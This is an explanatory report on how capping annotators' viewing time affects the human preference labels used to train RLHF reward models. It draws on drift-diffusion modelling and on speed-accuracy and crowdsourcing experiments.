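# Viewing-time limits on human preference labels: effects on reward models, and what vote aggregation can repair

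## What is a preference label, and what does a viewing limit change?

A preference label records which of two outputs a human annotator judged better for the same prompt. The outputs usually come from a language model. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

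Reading two long answers takes time, and annotators' time costs money. One way to spend less is to set a viewing limit, which caps how long the two outputs stay on the screen. The saving is real only if the reward model learns roughly the same thing from hurried labels as it would have from unhurried ones.

### From a choice to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to video games and simulated robots. Annotators watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. Later papers applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), annotators picked the best of four passages, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), they chose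 between two.

In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, for example, language models wrote several summaries of a Reddit post, and an annotator chose the better of two. The reward model started as a copy of a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusted it until its numbers predicted the annotators' choices. The language model being trained (the "policy") then wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy to raise the scores. A penalty that grew as the policy drifted from its starting model kept its text close to the kind the reward model had seen.

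People take part only in the first of these steps. In that project, a reward model trained on about 65,000 human comparisons scored a million summaries, so a mistake it learns from its labels can affect many outputs that no annotator reads.

Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

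Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs, and P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A. The log-odds of preferring A equal r_A minus r_B. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, while a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

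Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chooses B by mistake, the loss is 1.31, and the next update pushes the two scores towards each other. One mistake among thousands has little effect, but a general rise in mistakes shrinks the gap between the scores. If 73 in 100 unhurried annotators would choose A but only 60 in 100 hurried ones do, the gap that best fits the labels falls from 1 to about 0.4. A still ranks above B, but the ranking reverses once fewer than half of the hurried annotators choose A.

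Christiano and colleagues assumed from the start that annotators have a 10% chance of answering at random, because people sometimes err even when the difference is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses a given option never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward. The assumption covers only errors that are equally likely to favor either option.

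Developers now use preference labels from AI models as well as from humans, in proportions they do not publish. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Viewing limits, deadlines and quotas

Annotators can come under time pressure in several ways, and the differences affect what an experiment can show.

A viewing limit caps how long the material is visible, but not how long a person has to answer. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) used one for image classification in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*. Crowd workers saw a photograph of a dog for a fixed time and could select its breed only after the photograph disappeared. The researchers chose this design so that workers who had already begun to study the image could still submit an answer.

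A response deadline limits the time to submit an answer, after which the system refuses input. Lim and colleagues contrast their method with earlier crowdsourcing work by Cheng and colleagues, who disabled submissions when time ran out and counted unfinished answers as wrong. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes similar limits in commercial gig work that included reviewing generated output, where the tools timed out and gave the task to someone else.

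Pay per task, quotas, and performance statistics based on speed can also create time pressure indirectly, without a time limit on any single item. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, about data workers in the United States, lists time pressure among their working conditions, alongside low wages and unclear evaluation metrics. Hourly pay does not remove the pressure entirely. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour but kept only annotators who met minimum thresholds for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

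Some projects ask annotators to work quickly without enforcing a limit. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal practice questions, asked annotators to try not to spend more than 20 minutes on one evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer. Some of those evaluations came with documents of over 100 pages. Other projects set a minimum viewing time. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, locked the voting buttons for ten seconds so that annotators would watch each clip through at least once.

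Viewing limits, deadlines and quotas should produce different mistakes. Under a viewing limit, annotators can no longer see the responses after a set time, but they can still think about what they remember. A deadline limits the total time for reading, thinking and clicking, and it can produce missing answers as well as wrong ones. Under a quota, each annotator decides where to save time, so a fast label may come from a skilled reader or a careless one.

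The effect of a viewing limit also depends on the material. An annotator can take in a whole photograph in a short look, though perhaps not every detail. Annotators read text in order, so one who runs out of time may not have seen the end of the second answer.

The main argument for a viewing limit is that it saves money. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds on average to make a simple choice between two long responses. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons take more than 1,160 hours. A two-minute limit would cut reading time to about 333 hours, or yield about three times as many labels in the same hours, if answering is quick. Lambert puts the price of a smaller preference data contract at roughly $500,000, so a reduction that large is worth having. A limit also makes task length predictable, which helps a buyer who pays a flat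 rate set a fair one.

### What counts as a wrong label

Unlike a label for a dog's breed in a photograph, a preference between two summaries of a Reddit post can't be checked against a correct answer. When Ziegler and colleagues did the labeling themselves, they picked the same passage out of four about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with hired annotators less often, 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

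Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other 73% of the time when choosing between only two options, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Some of that rise may be due to politeness, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement came from one person noticing what another had missed. More time might reduce that kind of disagreement.

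A correct label can still favour a false answer, because the chosen answer is only the better of the two shown, as Lambert notes, and both may be false. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats preference data as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and on which two reasonable annotators may differ.

Measuring label error therefore requires a standard separate from the label. This could be the annotator's own judgement without time pressure, or an expert's judgement. Both approximate an ideal that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls "deliberative reward", the evaluation that whoever commissions the labels would want a person to make after taking in all the relevant information. The flip rate is the share of labels that mark the wrong output as better, according to the chosen standard.

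The annotator's own judgement is the better standard for isolating the effect of time, since the person and their tastes stay the same, but it varies between sessions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each participant had a fixed preference and misreported it equally often, and independently, in both sessions, then 68% agreement corresponds to a flip rate of 20% per session, leaving ties aside, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and the task, judging how an assistant uses its memory of a user, may be unusually hard to judge consistently. Still, any test of viewing limits needs to measure the disagreement beyond what two unhurried sessions would show. Even if hurried labels contradict the same annotators'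 unhurried ones on a third of pairs, the hurry may have done no harm.

Experts can catch mistakes that an annotator would miss even with unlimited time. But when expert judgments are the standard for correct labels, differences of taste get mixed with the effects of limited time. If an annotator prefers long answers and an expert prefers short ones, the annotator's label counts as an error even if the annotator would choose the same answer with more time.

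A more basic objection is that some labels express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about. If a labeller has no settled judgement, more viewing time cannot reveal one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably sound, and the idea of label error makes most sense for those comparisons.

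### Random errors and shared errors

Two sets of labels with the same flip rate can differ greatly in usefulness, depending on whether the errors are random or shared. A random error is one that an annotator makes independently of the others, with no common direction. A shared error is one that many annotators make in the same direction on the same item.

Take five annotators who each judge the same five pairs, giving 25 labels, of which five are wrong. In one case each annotator slips once, each on a different pair. Every pair then has four votes for the better output and one against, and the majority is right all five times. In the other case the five errors fall on a single pair, where the more fluent answer contains a false claim in its last paragraph and nobody had time to reach it. Four pairs now have a unanimous correct answer and the fifth has a unanimous wrong one. The flip rate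 is 20% in both cases. (Real random errors would not spread themselves so evenly, and some pairs would attract two or three by chance.)

The votes on that fifth pair don't show the mistake. Five annotators agree, and a sixth with the same viewing limit would probably agree with them.

Xing offers a compact way to write the two kinds of error down. The log-odds of choosing A become

η + β × (deliberative reward of A − deliberative reward of B)

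where β stands for how much attention the comparison receives and η for any pull towards one side that has nothing to do with the intended criterion, such as length, format or order on the screen. Let the true gap be 2 in A's favour. With β at 1 and no pull, 88% of annotators choose A. Cut β to 0.25 and the share falls to 62%, which means many more errors but still a majority on the right side. Now add a pull of −1, because B looks more polished, and only 38% choose A. The drop in attention by itself produces random error. The pull turns it into shared error, and it does so more easily when attention is low, since there is less of the true difference left to outweigh it.

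Xing expects real annotators to behave in the second way. People short of time or concentration check what is easy to check, such as fluency, length and a confident tone, and the result, Xing writes, "is not random noise around a fixed reward." Xing's argument is mainly mathematical, with a case study of public votes on chatbot answers that did not vary viewing time. This is a reason to look for shared errors under a viewing limit, but it does not establish how common they are.

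The same analysis distinguishes two kinds of hard comparison. Some pairs are hard because the outputs are nearly equal in value, and others because a large difference is difficult to see. Annotators can split evenly on either kind, and the Bradley-Terry model then assigns both outputs equal rewards. A mistake on the first kind matters little. A viewing limit is more worrying on the second, where annotators might have found the flaw with a few more minutes.

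### The links between a time limit and a reward model

A viewing limit can damage a reward model only if less time leads to more label errors. The damage then depends on whether those errors are random or shared among annotators, how many of each kind the reward model can tolerate, and how many a vote among several annotators can remove before training. No known published experiment caps viewing time for preference comparisons and then trains reward models on the resulting labels.

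The data that would allow a substitute are also scarce. The standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times, although logging them would take very little work (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*). Companies disclose little about how they collect their labels, and Lambert knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them. The evidence for each link therefore has to come from laboratory studies of hurried perception, crowdsourcing experiments on images and documents, and reward models trained on deliberately corrupted labels.

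## What does the speed-accuracy tradeoff predict about hurried choices?

The speed-accuracy tradeoff is the rise in errors when people decide in less time. In 1911, Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and grouped the answers by how long each one took. Accuracy varied systematically with response time. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, treats this as the first such result for choices and reports the same pattern in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

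In most of these experiments, people judge simple pictures in about a second or less. Applying the results to comparisons of two long texts requires a theory of how accuracy depends on time, one that holds for preferences as well as facts.

### The shape of the curve

To measure the tradeoff, experimenters make people answer at many different moments, some of them uncomfortably early, and record how accurate the answers are at each. Wickelgren (1977) described the usual result with one equation:

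d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and d′(t) = 0 before that

Here t is the time since the material appeared, and d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. For someone who judges items one at a time and doesn't favour either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

The delay δ is the time before the person has any useful information, so any answer given before then is a guess. The rate β sets how quickly accuracy rises after that. The ceiling λ is the accuracy the person would reach with unlimited time.

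Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds, the rate is 2 per second and the ceiling is a d′ of 3. At 0.3 seconds the person is right half the time. Accuracy rises to 83% at 0.8 seconds, 90% at 1.3 seconds and 92% at 1.8 seconds, against a ceiling of 93%. Each half-second closes about 63% of the remaining distance to the ceiling in d′, so the curve rises steeply at first and then has a knee, after which the gains are tiny. A time limit can reduce accuracy a great deal if it falls before the knee, but has almost no effect after it.

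For some simple tasks, researchers know when extra viewing time stops improving accuracy. *Vision for the blind* cites measurements showing that when people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, accuracy improves with viewing time up to about 400 to 450 milliseconds. A one-second viewing limit should therefore not reduce accuracy on that task.

People can have the same maximum accuracy but differ in how quickly they approach it. Heitz describes an experiment conducted with Engle in which people had to name the middle letter of a row while ignoring the letters around it, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working memory capacity started at the same accuracy and seemed to reach the same maximum, but the high-capacity group improved faster as deadlines lengthened when the surrounding letters conflicted with the middle one. If annotators differ in the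 same way, an untimed qualifying test would miss the difference, which would appear once they worked under a time limit.

Linguists have used the same curve to study how people read sentences. Dillon, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, review an experiment by McElree and colleagues on sentences such as "It was the scandal that the celebrity relished", in which readers must connect the verb to an object mentioned earlier. Adding clauses between the two lowered the ceiling on accuracy but did not change how fast accuracy approached it. More time after reading therefore did not fix the extra errors in the longer sentences. Timing started only when the final verb had been shown, so the curve leaves out the time spent reading the sentence.

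### How evidence becomes a choice

Wickelgren's equation describes the curve but doesn't explain it. The most widely used explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it triggers a choice.

Suppose an annotator is comparing outputs A and B, where A is better, and keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. On average the total moves towards A at a rate of v per second, called the drift, but each moment's change also includes random noise of size σ. The annotator chooses A if the total first reaches an upper boundary, +a, and B if it first reaches a lower boundary, −a. The boundaries are farther apart when the annotator is more cautious.

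Noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong boundary. To find out how often, suppose that A and B were equally likely to be the better output before the annotator looked. If the total now stands at x, the odds that A is better are exp(2vx/σ²) to 1, however long the total took to get there. An annotator who stops at a boundary is therefore right with odds of exp(2av/σ²) to 1, which means that

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²))

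Wider boundaries and stronger drift both raise accuracy. Wider boundaries also take longer to reach, and this produces the tradeoff.

Alan Turing and Abraham Wald independently worked out the statistical method of stopping at fixed odds. One of its uses was deciding from a sample whether to reject a batch of goods. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues analysed six models of two-way choices and found that five reduce to the drift-diffusion model. They also showed that this model carries out the fastest possible procedure for a given accuracy.

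A different formula applies when someone else decides when the annotator must answer. After T seconds the total has an average of vT and a standard deviation of σ√T. If the annotator picks whichever side the total is on,

accuracy = Φ(v√T/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Take a fairly hard comparison, with v/σ equal to 0.2 per √second. Accuracy is about 58% after 1 second, 66% after 4 seconds, 73% after 9 and 84% after 25. Doubling the distance between signal and noise takes four times as long.

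With boundaries set to give the same 84% accuracy, an annotator who chooses when to stop takes about 14 seconds on average for this comparison instead of 25, because they stop early whenever the evidence is clear. Halving the boundaries cuts the average to about 4 seconds and accuracy to 70%. Someone paying by the hour would then get more than three times as many labels, with nearly twice as many errors per hundred.

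In the forced-answer formula, accuracy approaches 100% as time grows, but measured accuracy levels off below that. Fuller versions of the model explain this by letting the drift vary from one judgment to the next. For example, an annotator who has misunderstood an answer will keep collecting evidence based on that misunderstanding. If the drift has mean v and standard deviation η, accuracy with unlimited time is Φ(v/η).

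### From the drift-diffusion model to Bradley-Terry

The drift-diffusion model leads to the Bradley-Terry model if the drift is proportional to the difference between the two rewards. Write v = k(r_A − r_B), where k converts reward into drift, and the accuracy formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2ak/σ²)(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by a scale factor of 2ak/σ². Hurrying an annotator lowers a, which shrinks the scale factor but doesn't change the rewards. The table shows the predicted effect of halving the boundaries.

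| Unhurried log-odds of choosing the better output | Share choosing it, unhurried | Share choosing it, boundaries halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

The better output still gets a majority in every row, and wider gaps still produce larger majorities. With enough labels, a reward model trained on hurried choices would rank the outputs in the same order as one trained on unhurried choices, but the differences between its scores would be half as large. The penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model would then count twice as much relative to the rewards, which a developer could correct by halving the penalty.

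Hurried choices are closest to a coin toss when the two outputs are similar in quality, but unhurried choices between those outputs are not much more accurate. Accuracy falls by the most percentage points when the unhurried log-odds of choosing the better output are about 2, which means nearly nine in ten unhurried annotators would choose it. When the gap in quality is very wide, hurrying barely reduces accuracy.

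These predictions assume that hurrying lowers everyone's boundaries to the same level. Echenique and colleagues point out that a common boundary corresponds to a common "temperature" in the Bradley-Terry model, meaning the same level of randomness in everyone's choices. If some annotators become much less careful than others, a single scale factor no longer describes them all. But the group as a whole will still lean towards the better output if each member does.

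It also assumes that hurried people weigh less evidence before they answer. They might instead guess on some comparisons and judge the rest as carefully as ever. Psychologists call this the fast-guess model, and it resembles the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model. The two accounts differ most on easy pairs. If annotators guessed on 30% of comparisons, 85% would choose the better output in the bottom row of the table, instead of 95%.

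Heitz reviews several experiments that count against guessing as the whole explanation. In one, Swensson set aside the trials that looked like guesses and found that accuracy on the remaining trials still rose with time when the task was difficult. Heitz also warns that very short deadlines push people into guessing, so both accounts may be right at different time limits.

The model also implies that quick answers often signal strong preferences, because a wide gap in value drives the evidence to a boundary sooner. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, and Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times this way to improve reward learning. Cutting the time available can still make every label worse. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* separates this effect of the time people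 have from the effect of the time they take. In the basic drift-diffusion model, the same person's quick and slow answers to the same pair are equally accurate, and quick answers look better across a whole dataset only because people answer easy pairs faster.

### Hurried choices between snacks

Most tests of the drift-diffusion model use questions of fact, such as which line is longer, but the brain may not handle preferences the same way. In *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) tested the model on choices between foods.

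Eight hungry Caltech students rated 50 snacks by how much they would like to eat them. They then made about 750 choices between pairs of snacks in each of two sessions. In one session the researchers told them to answer only when they were sure, and in the other to answer as quickly as possible. At the end they had to eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial, so a careless answer could leave them with a snack they liked less. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the student's earlier, unhurried ratings.

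When told to hurry, the students answered in 426 milliseconds on average instead of 574, and their accuracy fell from 83.2% to 75.7%. With only eight students, a drop that large could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.09). Six became less accurate and two more accurate, one of them by 14 percentage points. The experiment supports a speed-accuracy tradeoff for preferences but gives only a rough idea of its size.

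In both sessions, the drift rose almost linearly with the difference between the two ratings. The drift-diffusion model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model under this assumption, so the link between the two models has some support from real preferences. The fitted boundary was lower under time pressure for all eight students, as the account of hurrying above requires.

A second change fits that account less well. The drift became more variable from trial to trial for seven of the eight students, and its average standard deviation rose from 0.129 to 0.218 (again p = 0.09). Milosavljevic and colleagues suggest that people judge each item's value less accurately when they have less time to process it. If so, hurrying lowers the quality of the evidence as well as the amount. The resulting errors would still have no common direction as long as the extra variability differed from person to person.

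Both sessions showed the snacks for 20 milliseconds, so the experiment did not vary viewing time. Students in the slower session spent about 150 milliseconds longer thinking about pictures that had already disappeared, and this seems to have improved their choices. The result is mildly encouraging for viewing limits that don't also limit the time to answer, at least when a person can take in the material at a glance.

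The result that hurrying only shrinks the scale depends on all the evidence arriving in the same proportions from the start. Food choices may not meet this condition. Sullivan and Huettel (2021) extended the drift-diffusion model so that two qualities of a food, such as its taste and its healthfulness, could contribute evidence at different rates and from different moments. According to Neuroscience News' *When Taste and Healthfulness Compete, Taste Has a Hidden Advantage*, participants who took longer tended to pick healthier food. This could be because health-conscious people are slower. But if taste does enter the decision first, a time limit gives it extra weight, and hurried choices will favour different foods instead of being noisier versions of the same choices.

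### Deadlines, instructions and disappearing pictures

According to *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008), asking people for speed or accuracy changes how much information they require before deciding, while task difficulty changes the quality of that information. If every kind of time pressure changed only the amount of information people require, buyers of labels could treat every kind the same way.

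Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen (2020), in *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect*, tested this by combining two kinds of pressure. In the first experiment, 24 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The instructions stressed speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. Half the blocks of each kind also had a deadline of 1.35 seconds, after which the dots vanished and the computer stopped accepting answers.

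When people were told to be accurate and had no deadline, they were right 89% of the time and took 784 milliseconds. Adding a deadline lowered accuracy to 84%, asking for speed instead of accuracy lowered it to 78%, and doing both lowered it to 72%. People took almost the same time with only the deadline (564 milliseconds) as with only the request for speed (571 milliseconds), but they made fewer mistakes with the deadline, when they were still trying to be accurate.

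The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, where 24 other people judged which of two circles flashed more often. The same deadline and the request for speed each lowered accuracy from 85% to 76%, and people responded at similar speeds under both. Feedback may explain the difference, because people in the first experiment learned of their errors only in the blocks that stressed accuracy, while those in the third learned of theirs in every block. The tasks also differed, so this is a guess. If it is right, "be quick" instructions lower accuracy partly because people lose track of how many mistakes they make, which is hard to prevent when a label has no agreed correct answer.

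A tighter deadline reduced accuracy more. In the third experiment, cutting the deadline from 1.35 seconds to 0.683 seconds lowered accuracy from 76% to 70% among people told to be accurate.

Katsimpokis and colleagues fitted drift-diffusion models to the answers and found that the two kinds of pressure had different effects. Asking for speed lowered the boundaries from the start of each decision. A deadline made them close in faster as time passed, so people accepted weaker and weaker evidence as the deadline approached. The drift also fell in all three experiments when people were asked to be quick, and in two of the three under a deadline. Hurried people apparently got less evidence from what they saw and also required less evidence to decide.

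When decision boundaries close over time, an annotator who takes longer needs less evidence to choose, so later answers are less likely to be right. Close pairs tend to take longest, so they tend to be answered when the boundary is lowest. A deadline would therefore compress small reward differences more than large ones, and no single scale factor could undo this. It would still preserve the order of the differences, because stronger evidence for the better output can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse.

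Payments can have a similar effect without a visible timer. Heitz describes an experiment by Fitts in which people in the speed condition lost half a point for a correct answer that came too late, but only a tenth of a point for a wrong answer given in time. They sped up and made more errors, even though they weren't told to hurry. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison, and whose mistakes mostly go unnoticed, has much the same incentives.

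The closest laboratory match for a viewing limit is the response-signal method, in which people must answer as soon as they get a cue. In Reed's original 1973 version, the cue was the material disappearing. People could not predict when this would happen, so they had no reason to lower their standards beforehand, but accuracy still rose with the time they had. The limit in this method works by cutting off evidence. Heitz cites a later comparison by Dambacher and Hübner, which found surprisingly similar curves for response signals and deadlines, with somewhat lower accuracy under response signals.

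Unlike Reed's participants, annotators with a viewing limit know the limit and can think for as long as they like afterwards. Knowing the limit may lead them to rush before it arrives, as people do under a deadline. On balance, the laboratory evidence suggests that a viewing limit on simple material would act like a mild deadline, causing more errors on difficult comparisons but leaving the right answer in the majority.

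### Why text is different

The drift-diffusion model suits material that annotators can see in full before choosing, such as the short clips that Christiano and colleagues used. In a dot display or a photograph, evidence about the whole comparison is available almost at once, and more time lets people extract more of it.

People take in the evidence in a text in order, as they read. Adults read silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so reading two 200-word answers once takes about 100 seconds, not counting the prompt or any time to think. That is more than 200 times the viewing time at which accuracy stops improving in the moving-dots task.

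Under a 30-second viewing limit, a person reading at that pace gets through 120 words, a little over half of the first answer, and never reaches the second. A 60-second limit allows all of the first answer and 40 words of the second. On Wickelgren's curve, the second answer has a delay of 50 seconds, and each later sentence has a longer one. Accuracy can stay flat for a long stretch and then jump when the reader reaches the sentence that shows which answer is better, so the curve has no single knee.

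If the fluent answer in the earlier example comes second and the false claim near its end is at the 180th word, an annotator who reads the answers in order reaches the claim after 95 seconds. Under any shorter limit, the claim contributes no evidence. Neither wider boundaries nor unlimited time to answer afterwards would help, because an annotator cannot reconsider a sentence they have not read. The snack experiment differs in this respect, since the students had seen both pictures.

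The forced-answer formula can show how much a time limit may distort labels. In an example with invented numbers, annotators under a limit skim both answers and look for the flaw in the worse one only after 95 seconds. Until then, the worse answer's polish produces a weak drift in the wrong direction, with v/σ equal to −0.05 per √second. After 30 seconds, 39% of annotators would choose the better answer, and after 60 seconds only 35%. Extra time within this range makes the labels worse because the polish has longer to sway annotators. If finding the flaw then adds 15 units of evidence, in units where σ is 1, the share choosing the better answer rises to about 85%.

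Before the jump, the majority picks the wrong option, so the reward model's ranking reverses. Under the Bradley-Terry result, by contrast, hurrying can shrink the difference between two rewards but not reverse it. That result holds when time limits reduce how much evidence people gather from everything in front of them, but not when a limit removes one part of the evidence altogether and the rest favors the wrong option.

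Many annotators will skim, compare the openings or look at the formatting instead of reading at a steady pace until the text disappears, and someone who knows the subject may go straight to the doubtful claim. They can still learn a lot by skimming, especially when the difference between two answers is visible throughout, as with a clumsy style or the wrong language, but they can't give every sentence as much attention as they would in a full reading. McElree's result on longer sentences also suggests that people who answer from memory may find it harder to connect details that were far apart in the text, though a finding about single sentences may not carry over unchanged to whole answers.

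A viewing limit that is meant to let raters see all the evidence must be at least as long as the reading time, which increases with the length of the answers. Two minutes is enough for the average reader to read a pair of 200-word answers, with about 20 seconds left for the prompt and for thought. With two 400-word answers, the same reader would run out of time before getting halfway through the second.

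## What happened when crowd workers' time was capped?

Researchers have capped crowd workers' time on photographs, sentences, news articles and arguments about short stories, with limits from a tenth of a second to two minutes. Nearly all of these tasks have a correct answer, or at least an expert's answer, so the researchers could count mistakes. Short limits clearly made the labels worse in some experiments, made almost no difference in others, and seemed to improve them in one series.

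### A second is enough for most photographs

Lim and colleagues hired 30 people through the platform Prolific to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Everyone first looked through 500 training photographs and then had to identify at least 27 out of 30 correctly with no time limit. Ten people worked under each of three viewing limits: 100, 1,000 and 2,500 milliseconds. Each person judged 250 photographs. After each photograph, ten masking images appeared for 20 milliseconds each, to stop people from continuing to examine what they had just seen. They could then take as long as they liked to click on a breed.

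Average accuracy was 88.3% at 100 milliseconds, 97.8% at one second and 96.0% at two and a half seconds. These figures treat Cairn and Yorkshire terriers as one breed, because participants found them especially hard to tell apart. Extending the viewing time from 100 milliseconds to one second eliminated about four in five errors. The 100-millisecond limit reduced accuracy most when the dog took up little of the picture. On the 16 such photographs, accuracy was 69% at 100 milliseconds and 95% at one second.

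Nobody knows why accuracy dipped at the longest limit. Lim and colleagues suspect boredom. People in that group couldn't answer until the photograph disappeared, and four of the ten complained that the task was too slow. Chance is also plausible, since one careless person scoring about 80% would lower a ten-person average by that much. Lim and colleagues recommend letting people answer before the limit expires.

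The experiment had no untimed group, so Lim and colleagues compared their results with CIFAR-10H, an existing set of labels from 2,571 people who had no time limit. The one-second group did about as well as those people, and the other two groups did worse. But CIFAR-10H uses low-resolution images of broad categories such as frogs and trucks, and its labels came from a different platform. The match is reassuring, but it can't establish that one second is as good as unlimited time for recognising dogs.

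Lim and colleagues also conclude that workers prefer shorter limits, because the gap between positive and negative feelings on a mood questionnaire was widest in the 100-millisecond group. The evidence is weak, because the questionnaire asked people how they generally feel and nobody tried more than one limit. The reported test statistic, 737, is also impossible for 30 people, because it can't exceed the number of observations minus one. The calculation probably counted each person many times. Six of the ten people in the 100-millisecond group wrote that the limit was too short.

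Other experiments suggest that the time people need depends heavily on how hard the picture is. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), crowd workers who saw ordinary objects for 100 milliseconds reached about 92% of their accuracy at two seconds. Recognising what a person in a photograph is doing takes longer. Participants in *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020) were right 72% to 80% of the time after 50 milliseconds, depending on the activity, and more than 90% after 800 milliseconds. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used pictures cut down to the minimum that people can still recognise. Participants recognised 32% of them after 200 milliseconds and 46% after 500, and did better with unlimited time than with two seconds.

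Judging quality may be more like spotting a fake than naming a breed. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people viewed each picture for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or for as long as they liked, then said whether it was a real photograph or AI-generated. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving at about five seconds, but accuracy on AI-generated pictures rose from 77% at five seconds to 80% at ten and 82% at twenty, as people found flaws such as malformed hands or impossible objects.

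With a one-second view, people did worse than chance on 43% of the AI-generated pictures, meaning most viewers took those pictures for real. Asking more people to take a one-second look at them would only have confirmed the wrong answer. The share of pictures that most viewers got wrong fell to 30% at five seconds, 25% at ten and 17% at twenty, and unlimited time did not reduce it further.

A short view can also change what people pay attention to. In *Salient Object Subitizing* (2016), crowd workers counted the prominent objects in a picture. Cutting the view to a fraction of a second left most answers unchanged. The researchers suspect that where answers changed, hurried viewers gave extra weight to objects in the centre.

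### Hiding the material or refusing the answer

Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, compared ten common kinds of crowd work, from yes-or-no questions about pictures to online searches. In their first study, workers did each kind of task under several deadlines, and the answer box stopped working when time ran out. They call the plot of error rate against deadline an error-time curve. For one task, the chance of a wrong or unfinished answer fell from 95% after one second to 10% after about two and a half seconds.

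In their third study, Cheng and colleagues set a viewing limit instead of a deadline. They hid the material when time ran out but let 60 workers answer whenever they were ready. They then calculated how long workers needed to see the material to bring the error rate down to 10%, and divided this by the time workers needed under a deadline. The table gives both times for five of the tasks, with the second column calculated from that ratio where necessary.

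| Task | Viewing time needed | Total time needed under a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a picture | 0.6 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Choose the best category for a picture | 2.3 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Find a spelling error in a sentence | 2.2 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Add two numbers | 1 second | 8 seconds |
| Copy a phrase exactly | 5.4 seconds | 10 seconds |

People adding two numbers need to see them for only about a second and spend the rest of the time calculating and typing. A limit that gives workers plenty of time to view a task can therefore be far too short as a deadline for answering it. For example, one second is ample for looking at a picture before answering a yes-or-no question, but many workers would not have time to click an answer within that second.

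People also take longer than they need when nobody hurries them. Without a limit, workers spent 10.9 seconds on average finding a spelling error, about twice the 5.5 seconds that were enough for 90% accuracy. A well-chosen limit might save some of that time with little loss of accuracy.

All of these results depend on knowing the right answer, which preference labels don't have, so the fourth study is more relevant to them. Forty workers did one kind of task under seven time limits, then answered the same questions again in a new order with no limit. Cheng and colleagues counted a hurried answer as correct if it matched the same worker's later, untimed answer. When workers had to choose which of five actions a picture showed, 82% of their answers failed to match with a half-second limit, about what guessing would produce. With a five-second limit, only 3% did.

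Cheng and colleagues also counted how many different answers workers gave to the same question. For the task with five actions, the average fell from 3.5 answers per picture when workers had half a second to 1.2 when they had five seconds. This method takes less work because nobody has to answer twice. But it uses agreement as a measure of accuracy, so if hurried workers all make the same mistake, the curve shows an improvement.

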